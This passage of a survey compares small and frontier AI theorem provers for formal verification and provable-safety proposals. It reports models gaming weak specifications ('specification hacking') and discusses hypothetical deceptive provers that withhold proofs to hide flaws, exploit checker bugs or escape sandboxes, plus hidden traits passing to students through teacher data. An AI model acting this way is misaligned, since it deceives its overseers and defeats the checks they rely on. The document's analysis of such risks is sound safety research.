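Dafny checks programs automatically, so developers can use the result as a reward in training. In the reinforcement-learning half of his May 2026 thesis, Tan trained open models on Dafny tasks derived from programming exercises. The share of programs that Dafny accepted rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. But some of the models' programs exploited weak specifications instead of solving the exercise, much as `badSort` does, which Tan calls specification hacking.

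He then removed tasks with weak or exploitable specifications and let the model revise its programs after reading Dafny's messages. On the cleaned tasks, the success rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%, a smaller improvement, but more of it reflects real skill.

Tan also distinguishes raw success from strict success, which requires the model to leave the specification unchanged and avoid commands that make Dafny assume something without proof. This catches a model that weakens the specification, but not one that satisfies a specification that was too weak from the start.

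The other half of the thesis keeps the model unchanged and adds a scaffold in Lean that splits problems recursively, as Hilbert does. On a pilot set of vericoding tasks, the scaffold raised the pass rate from 46.2% to 69.2%. Those percentages are consistent with a set of 13 tasks or a multiple of 13, so the gain could be as small as three tasks. On Verina, the scaffold solved 7 of 42 tasks that it had previously failed. Results were weak on a harder set of 190 tasks that Tan built from a verified cryptography library.

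### A reward for partial proofs

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the best result so far for a trained open model in Dafny in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*. They trained Qwen models of several sizes on DafnyBench, a collection of programs and proofs written by people. Goedel-Prover-V2 could not learn from a theorem when every attempt failed. Ma and colleagues address this problem by giving credit for partial proofs.

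When a proof fails, Dafny reports which proof obligations remain. The team sorts them into kinds, such as postconditions and array-bounds checks, and calculates

$$\Omega = \frac{\sum_c w_c\, r_c}{\sum_c w_c}$$

where *r*_c is the share of obligations of kind *c* that the attempt proved and *w*_c is a weight. When the model writes the code as well, postconditions have weight 1 and bounds checks 0.5. An attempt that proves one of two postconditions and all the bounds checks therefore scores (0.5 + 0.5)/1.5, or about 0.67.

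A complete proof earns 2 extra points. If the model changed the specification, the system withholds this bonus and deducts 1 point. It deducts 3 points if the model told Dafny to assume something it should have proved. A partial proof that does neither therefore always scores at least as well as a complete proof of an altered specification. The team fixes the list of obligations in advance, so the model can't earn credit by adding easy ones.

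The table shows results on DafnyBench problems kept out of training. The Qwen rows are for the trained models, and every model had one run of up to 20 turns per problem.

| Model | Annotations for given code | Code and annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 22.6% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3, 4B | 51.6% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 53.2% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3, 14B | 51.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3.6, 35B (3B active) | 76.7% | 93.5% |
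| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.7% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.4% | 97.6% |

The 35B model is about level with Sonnet 4.6 when it writes code and annotations together. The percentages are consistent with a test of 124 problems, which would mean it leads by one problem. When it annotates someone else's code, it scores 14 points below Sonnet and almost 19 below Opus. The first task may suit it better because a model that writes its own code can choose a version that is easy to prove. The small models are far behind on both tasks.

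Two features of the experiment raise the trained model's reported score. Ma and colleagues saved many versions during training and reported the one that did best on the test problems. The 93.5% result also uses a second trained model that rewrites the annotations, and a run without it reached 88.7%.

The partial credit made a large difference. With a pass-or-fail reward and otherwise the same training, the 35B model's score on code and annotations rose from 66.1% to 71.0%. Training it to imitate finished proofs lowered its score to 53.2%. Some of the skill carried over to Verus, which the model hadn't trained on. Its score on a set of short tasks there rose from 17.2% to 36.6%.

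The team also trained the 35B model on SWE-Proof, which is based on real bug reports from Python projects. The model writes a small verified program that captures how the corrected software should behave. The trained model verified 100% of the test problems, compared with 95.4% for Sonnet 4.6 and 97.3% for Opus 4.7. But the models may have been tested on different numbers of problems, because all the trained model's scores on this test are multiples of 1/32 and the Claude models' scores aren't.

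In another experiment, the model also had to repair the actual project. Its verified programs passed in up to 89.9% of cases, but its repairs passed the project's own tests in at most 72.5%. The proof covers only the small program, and nothing guarantees that the repair behaves the same way.

### Learning Verus from Claude

The strongest trained model for Verus is VeruSyn, a mid-sized model built on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and described in *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems*. Its developers generated 6.9 million short Rust programs with specifications and proofs that Verus accepted, using models that started from nearly 1,000 examples by Verus experts and data from an earlier project, SAFE. They then added 4,557 worked examples of Claude Sonnet 4.5 proving Verus programs, including its reasoning and corrections.

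The main test has 560 proof tasks from real systems, none of which appeared in the training data. The code and specification are given, and both models had the same number of samples:

| Samples per task | VeruSyn, 32B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100, no feedback | 39%, at $0.17 | 46%, at $8.04 |
| Up to 600, with Verus's error messages | 49%, at $0.61 | 54%, at $39.24 |

Claude leads by five to seven points when both models get the same number of samples, but the trained model scores higher for 61 cents than Claude does for $8. On 150 small algorithmic programs, the trained model is slightly ahead even with equal samples, at 75% to Claude's 72%. But neither model worked as an agent in these comparisons, and the developers note that Claude writes better proofs when it works as one.

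Claude's examples account for most of the gain on real systems. Before training, the Qwen model solved 10% of these tasks. Training on the 6.9 million synthetic programs alone raised this to 15%, while training on the 4,557 examples from Claude alone raised it to 35%. The synthetic data helped more on the small algorithmic programs.

Earlier training sets show the same mismatch between small programs and real systems. SAFE contains about 10,000 verified programs from a collection of coding exercises, and AlphaVerus translated its data from 247 small Dafny programs. In VeruSyn's experiments, training the same Qwen model on SAFE's data raised its score on the small programs from 3% to 65% but lowered its score on the real systems from 10% to 6%. With AlphaVerus's data, the model scored 22% on the small programs and 11% on the real systems.

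### Specifications from ordinary tests

All these trained models receive a finished specification. *FVSpec* (Dougherty, von Hippel and colleagues, 2026) studied where specifications for ordinary software might come from. Many programmers already write property-based tests, which run a function on random inputs and check a general rule that is close to a theorem, for instance that a sorting function returns a sorted permutation of its input.

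The team collected 7,413 different tests from public Python projects and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 translate them, and the functions they test, into Lean. The models produced usable statements for only 35% of the tests. In 41% of the resulting 9,415 tasks, they failed to translate the function and left a placeholder, so proving these tasks shows little about the original code.

Some failures were easy to filter out. When an agent couldn't work out what a function returns, it sometimes gave the function a return type with only one possible value. The resulting theorem, that the function returns that value, is true of any function with that return type. Lean rejected other statements because they used names that don't exist.

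Other mistakes got through. One test came from software that keeps public alerts in a dictionary, where a new alert replaces an old one with the same reference and a cancellation deletes it. The Lean version was a plain list that only grows, and its theorem was that adding alerts one by one gives back the list of alerts. The theorem is true, and its statement scored 0.75 out of 1 on the team's automatic measure of faithfulness, above the median of 0.65, but it omits the replacements and deletions that made the original software worth checking. Leanstral had a related problem when searching for bugs, as most of the violated properties it had inferred did not correspond to real bugs.

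Dougherty and colleagues also measured how often frontier models could prove or disprove the statements. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 solved an average of 70% of a sample labelled easy and 49% of a sample labelled hard. The team didn't test a small model.

The little evidence on small models comes from *Re:Form* (2025), which used reinforcement learning to train small Qwen models to write Dafny code with its annotations. It reports most of its results for a 3-billion-parameter version. For about 8% of the problems, at least one of 128 samples contained a new and meaningful postcondition. Dafny can check that a new postcondition is true of the code, but a person has to decide whether it describes what the program was meant to do.

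## What provable-safety work would ask of a small prover

The seL4 proofs and the Dafny tasks concern ordinary programs. People who want to make AI safe by proof also want proofs about controllers, neural networks and the chance that an AI system will cause harm, and no benchmark in this comparison tests a prover on those. A small prover would help them only if it could write the proofs they need and were safer to use than a frontier model.

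### What the proposals want proved

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want powerful AI to consist of proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that it meets a specification. Secure hardware would check the proof and refuse to run any program without one. People would write the specification with help from AI, and AI would find a suitable algorithm, write the code and prove it correct.

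Many of the first targets of provable-safety work concern software security, such as a computer that nobody can log in to without valid credentials. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) also proposes translating C programs into Rust, with a proof that both versions behave the same way, and replacing old infrastructure software with verified versions. There is a precedent for this in seL4 and other verified components, which withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter (Ammann, *Safeguarded AI* programme thesis, May 2026).

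VeriSoftBench, the seL4 tests, Verina and DafnyBench all resemble provable-safety work. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro asked for a large database of correct programs with specifications and proofs, and these collections partly supply one. But they are small compared with the eventual task. Ammann wants tools for proofs that may be several orders of magnitude larger than any written so far.

A controller is a program that steers a physical process. To prove one safe, engineers often look for a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check and whose existence implies safety. Suppose a controller adjusts the water level *x* in a tank once a minute, moving it halfway towards 5 metres, while rain and leaks change it by an amount *d* of at most 1 metre. The next level is

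$$x' = x + \frac{5-x}{2} + d, \qquad |d| \le 1$$

If the level *x* is within 2 metres of 5, then the level a minute later, *x*′, satisfies |*x*′ − 5| ≤ |*x* − 5|/2 + 1 ≤ 2, so it is also within 2 metres of 5. By induction it stays there, and a tank 8 metres tall never overflows. The certificate is the condition |*x* − 5| ≤ 2, which works like a loop invariant in Dafny. Lean's `linarith` can prove the induction step once somebody has written the absolute values as inequalities.

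If the controller is a neural network, its formula replaces (5 − *x*)/2 and may contain millions of multiplications. Ammann warns that a written proof may be infeasible for some networks, such as one that keeps a power grid stable. The alternative in her programme is to train a second network as the certificate and then check it. Most of the search would then be training a network instead of writing Lean, which might leave a small prover with little to do.

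The most ambitious target is a bound on harm. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of screening orders for synthetic DNA, where an AI system would have to verify for each sequence that the risk of harmful uses stays below a conservative limit. The proof would depend on a world model of how molecular structure relates to disease, which is much harder to write down than the rules of a programming language. Where people's behaviour matters, the model would specify a set of possible behaviours, and the proof would have to cover all of them.

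| What has to be proved | Example | Closest benchmarks in this comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A program meets its specification | Nobody can log in without valid credentials | VeriSoftBench, Verina, DafnyBench, the seL4 tests |
| A controller or neural network stays within limits | A network keeps a power grid stable | None |
| The chance of harm stays below a bound | A DNA synthesis machine rejects dangerous orders | None |

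Researchers who verify neural networks have their own methods and a large literature, so they may have suitable tests, but none of the small-prover scores in this comparison comes from that field. Some provable-safety work wouldn't need a prover, because Dalrymple and colleagues also accept guarantees from statistical methods whose estimates converge with more computation.

### Would such proofs be worth having?

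*On Controllability of AI* (2020), which predates both proposals, argues that even if somebody built a safe AI system, nobody could prove it was safe. It quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who points out that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. He also doubts that anyone could prove in advance that a system would stay close to its original goal, unless the system had a fictitious design that needs an infeasible amount of computation. Another objection is that hard guarantees are impossible because AI systems adapt and make mistakes in environments nobody can predict.

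Dalrymple and colleagues answer the point about physics. They consider current theories accurate in the conditions where today's AI systems operate, and the specification could forbid a system from leaving those conditions. They concede that proofs based on fundamental physics would take immense computation.

They also reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model. A model can include an estimate of its own unreliability. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee proved for *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least

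$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With an error rate of one in 10,000, this comes to about 90% for 1,000 steps but less than 0.01% for 100,000 steps. The reply is sound, but it means guarantees over long periods need extremely accurate models.

A second reply is that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an accurate model inside a neural network may be unreadable to people. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate. Their best reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit.

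Tegmark and Omohundro try to avoid the complexity of neural networks. They expect networks to discover useful algorithms and other AI tools to convert these into ordinary code, which is easier to verify. They also claim that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. They derive this from a theorem of Gödel's and the fact that computers have finitely many states. However, a prover can fail to find a proof that exists, so a system may still be safe when the prover fails.

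The critics' doubts are least persuasive in software security, where the world model can be little more than a description of the program's inputs and of what an attacker can do. The main funder in this area has also moved to security. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple founded the programme, and Ammann now directs it. It originally aimed to build a consensus that people should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs. Ammann now thinks timely international agreement on this is less likely, and ARIA is instead spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

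### One hundred proof obligations

The case for a small trusted prover depends on three premises: a small prover can write the proofs, it is more trustworthy than a frontier model, and trust in the prover still matters when a checker verifies the proofs. If any of these is false, the main reason left to prefer a small prover is its lower cost.

Almost all the evidence on whether small provers can do provable-safety work comes from software. Small models with search tools proved most of the seL4 test theorems after training on that project, but small models were far behind frontier models on DafnyBench. On VeriSoftBench's unfamiliar projects, even the 32-billion-parameter Goedel model proved very little without feedback.

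Even a much better average might not be enough, because a verification is complete only when every obligation has a proof. Suppose there are 100 obligations and a prover closes each one independently with probability 0.95. The chance that it closes all of them is

$$0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$$

or about 0.6%. On average it leaves five open. For an even chance of closing all 100, it would need a success rate of 99.3% on each.

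Retries improve this result if the attempts are independent. Lean shows which obligations are still open, so the prover can retry only those. With two attempts, each obligation stays open with probability 0.05², or 0.0025, and the chance of closing all 100 rises to 78%. With three attempts, it is about 99%.

But attempts at the same obligation usually aren't independent, because some obligations are harder than others. A prover might always close 90 of 100 obligations and close each of the other ten half the time. Its average success rate is still 95%, and its chance of closing everything rises from 0.1% after one attempt to 99% after ten. Another prover with the same average might always close 95 and never close the other five, so more attempts wouldn't help. On hard problems, small provers have looked more like the second. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, for instance, gained little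 on PutnamBench from 32 times as many attempts.

Failures on different obligations can also be correlated. If all 100 depend on one unfamiliar definition, a prover that can't use it correctly may fail on all of them. In the extreme case, it proves all 100 obligations 95% of the time and none the other 5%. With a 95% success rate on each obligation, the chance of proving all 100 can be anywhere from 0 to 95%. Shared definitions are a realistic cause of correlated failures, since specialized provers did badly on the TaoBench exercises with many unfamiliar definitions.

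To predict whether a prover can finish a project, a team needs to know how the prover's failures are distributed across obligations, which benchmark averages don't show. The obligations left unproved also deserve special attention, because an obligation may be unproved because it is false, and the program may then contain the kind of bug the team was looking for.

### What a checker leaves to trust

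As Tegmark and Omohundro argue, people can validate a proof regardless of the aims of the AI that wrote it, but users rely on more than the proof itself.

One risk is a bug in the checker. The false Collatz proof passed two separately written kernels, and a capable, deceptive model could search for such a bug. Running more independent kernels reduces the risk, especially if one of them has been proved correct. A simpler checker would also help. Tegmark and Omohundro mention one for Metamath that is only 300 lines of Python, though Metamath lacks Lean's strong tactics.

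A weak specification is a bigger problem, because no kernel can detect it. Ammann notes that as AI writes more of the proofs, trust becomes concentrated in the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit. An untrusted prover can't weaken a specification that people have written and locked in advance.

Some tasks require the prover to write definitions as well as proofs, and SqueezeBench shows one way to limit the danger. Manrique and colleagues require each submission to put its new definition in a separate file of at most 64 KiB, which may contain only plain definitions. Later statements build on this file but never on the file with the proofs, so the part people have to trust stays small.

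The programs around the kernel matter as well, because agents have sometimes got incomplete proofs accepted when those programs checked too little.

No checker can show whether a prover has failed on purpose. Suppose a model verifying a system that contains AI agents can prove 99 of 100 obligations, and discovers that the last is false because the system has a flaw. It could conceal the flaw by reporting only that it found no proof. Its users might then rely on testing for that obligation, and the flaw would remain. None of the evaluations in this comparison tests for this behaviour.

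Users could make deliberate failure harder to hide by giving the same proof obligation to unrelated models and by mixing in obligations whose proofs they already have. A single failure would still be weak evidence that a model failed deliberately. Letson and colleagues found that different provers solve different subsets of SorryDB, so one prover can simply be unable to find a proof that another finds. Small provers fail so often that a deliberate failure would be especially hard to notice.

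Trust in the prover therefore still matters, but mostly for the obligations it leaves open and for anything it writes besides proofs.

### Does being small earn trust?

Dalrymple and colleagues give the best argument for a limited prover. They describe an AI agent that can only interact with a formal theorem prover and add to a library of formal facts. It would learn only from mathematics and computer science, so it would know little about the outside world and have few ways to gain power in it. They think AI systems below roughly human-level capability could do much of the verification work almost as well as experts.

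This argument depends more on narrow training and isolation than on size, though a small model is easier to isolate because it can run on a single graphics card with no network connection. A model that struggles with long proofs is also unlikely to find a new bug in Lean's kernel.

Existing provers only partly fit the description. Goedel-Prover-V2 and Pythagoras-Prover started as general models, so they learned much more than mathematics. AlphaProof's narrowly trained network fits better, though Gemini supplied its practice problems. Leanstral 1.5 can edit files and run shell commands, which makes it a better prover but weakens the argument that it could do little harm.

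A smaller network should also be easier to inspect, because researchers have fewer parameters to trace and can run more experiments. But Tegmark and Omohundro describe the inner workings of language models as far too messy for easy formal verification, and a model with 8 billion parameters is still a language model. Open weights matter at least as much as size, because outsiders can't examine the parameters of a closed model.

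Most of the small provers in this comparison learned from a chain of larger teachers, which raises another doubt. Lean removes invalid proofs from the training data, but a theorem usually has many valid proofs, and the teacher's habits determine which one the student sees. Those habits also determine the variable names, the comments and the reasoning written before a proof. These details could conceivably transmit something other than skill.

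### Hidden traits in training data

Experiments provide evidence that such transmission can happen. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) follows up a 2025 study by Cloud and colleagues. In the basic experiment, researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and have it continue sequences of random three-digit numbers. They discard outputs containing anything except numbers and separators, then train a student on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes names cats far more often than before, though its training data never mentioned cats.

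Nief and colleagues show that the effect depends heavily on the method of training. They used LoRA, which leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and learns a small correction to them. For each matrix *W*₀ of parameters, the trained model uses

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where *B* and *A* are thin matrices, α sets the size of the correction, and the rank *r* is the number of columns in *B*. If *W*₀ has 4,096 rows and columns, changing it freely means adjusting about 16.8 million numbers. A correction of rank 8 has only about 65,500.

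For the traits that did pass to the student, the effect was usually strongest at an intermediate rank. The best rank was 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and a preference for dolphins didn't pass at any rank. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters in the ordinary way, and they found no effect in Llama 3.1, another open model.

It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction given before a user's question. The default prompt for their main test model, Qwen2.5-7B, tells the model that it is Qwen, made by Alibaba Cloud. The table shows how often students named wolves after training at rank 32 on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher. The rate before training was 8.9%.

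| Prompt during training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with empty prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

The trait appeared strongly when training and testing both used the Qwen prompt or both used the ChatGPT prompt, and weakly or not at all otherwise. In the cat and eagle experiments, applying the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" reproduced most of the effect, and applying it everywhere except that word removed the effect.

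These results are partly reassuring for small provers, since developers who train all of a model's parameters may avoid the problem. But the paper's title may be too strong. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models they trained through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that training works.

A safety test could miss a trait that appears only with the training prompt if it uses a different prompt. Provers usually run with the prompt format they saw in training, and traits appeared most strongly under that condition. Tests for hidden traits should therefore use the exact prompt the prover will have in real work.

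The experiments used number sequences and harmless preferences, so they don't show that a teacher's willingness to sabotage could pass to a student through checked Lean proofs. A more ordinary possibility is that a student shares its teacher's blind spots. The Goedel and Pythagoras models come from one chain of teachers, and all of them failed some of the same miniF2F problems. The difficulty of those problems may explain much of the overlap, but a student is still a poor choice for a second opinion on problems its teacher failed.

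### Four ways to divide the work

A team that wants to verify a system could arrange its provers in at least four ways:

| Arrangement | Ability so far | What users have to trust besides the specification and checker |
|---|---|---|
| Small prover alone | Weak on unfamiliar projects and long proofs | The small prover and its training data |
| Frontier planner with a small prover | Strong on competition problems, little tested on software | That the planner is really trying |
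| Frontier prover with independent checkers | Strongest on most benchmarks | That the prover is really trying, and that it can't escape its sandbox |
| Small prover for routine obligations, people or stronger models for the rest | Depends on how much is routine | Whoever handles the hard obligations |

Only a small prover working alone keeps frontier models entirely out of the verification, though they may have influenced its training. This approach makes most sense for a project that already has thousands of proofs to train on, as seL4 does, and a team that can finish the remaining proofs by hand.

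Hilbert showed that pairing a frontier planner with a small prover works well on miniF2F, but the pairing adds only limited safety. Although a dishonest planner couldn't get a false theorem past Lean, it chooses which lemmas the small prover attempts, so it could still keep a proof from being finished, and a checker can't remove that risk. The small prover mainly saves money, and Goedel-Architect was cheap without one.

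ARIA has chosen to rely on frontier models. It had planned a competition to fund a team to develop specialized AI for its verification tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he cancelled the competition because he expected frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon. According to Ammann, the £18 million set aside for it went to the tools. When ARIA invited proposals for its cybersecurity projects, *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* told teams to use whatever AI they could get. ARIA also plans to release its tools openly so that frontier companies can train on them, which could widen the gap between their models and small provers.

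This decision was based on ability and timing, and Dalrymple didn't compare the trustworthiness of small and large provers. The programme assumes that AI agents can help a great deal even if nobody trusts them blindly. But Ammann acknowledges that how much they help depends on how aligned and reliable they are, and she lists whether frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030 as an open question. If they don't, a weaker prover might become more attractive despite its limits.

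SqueezeBench pairs frontier provers with independent checkers. Manrique and colleagues inspect the submitted files before building any code, then limit the computation each proof may use and check it with two kernels. They never edit an old statement, so anyone can later recheck every accepted proof against its original statement. These precautions deal with invalid proofs and altered statements, but they don't reveal whether an agent has withheld a proof.

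A small prover is most reliable on routine obligations, but giving it only those can leave most of the work undone. The theorems that the seL4 system proved accounted for only 36.2% of the human-written proof lines in its test. If effort is proportional to proof length and the test theorems are typical, about 13 of the original 20 person-years of work would remain.

A team could hand that remainder to a frontier model, but then the model it trusts least would handle the obligations most likely to be false. As a precaution, the team could have several unrelated models try both to prove and to disprove each one. In the 100-obligation example, a stronger model with an independent 0.95 chance of closing each of the five leftovers would close all five 77% of the time. The real figure would probably be lower, because the leftovers are the hardest of the hundred. People would have to settle whatever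 remained.
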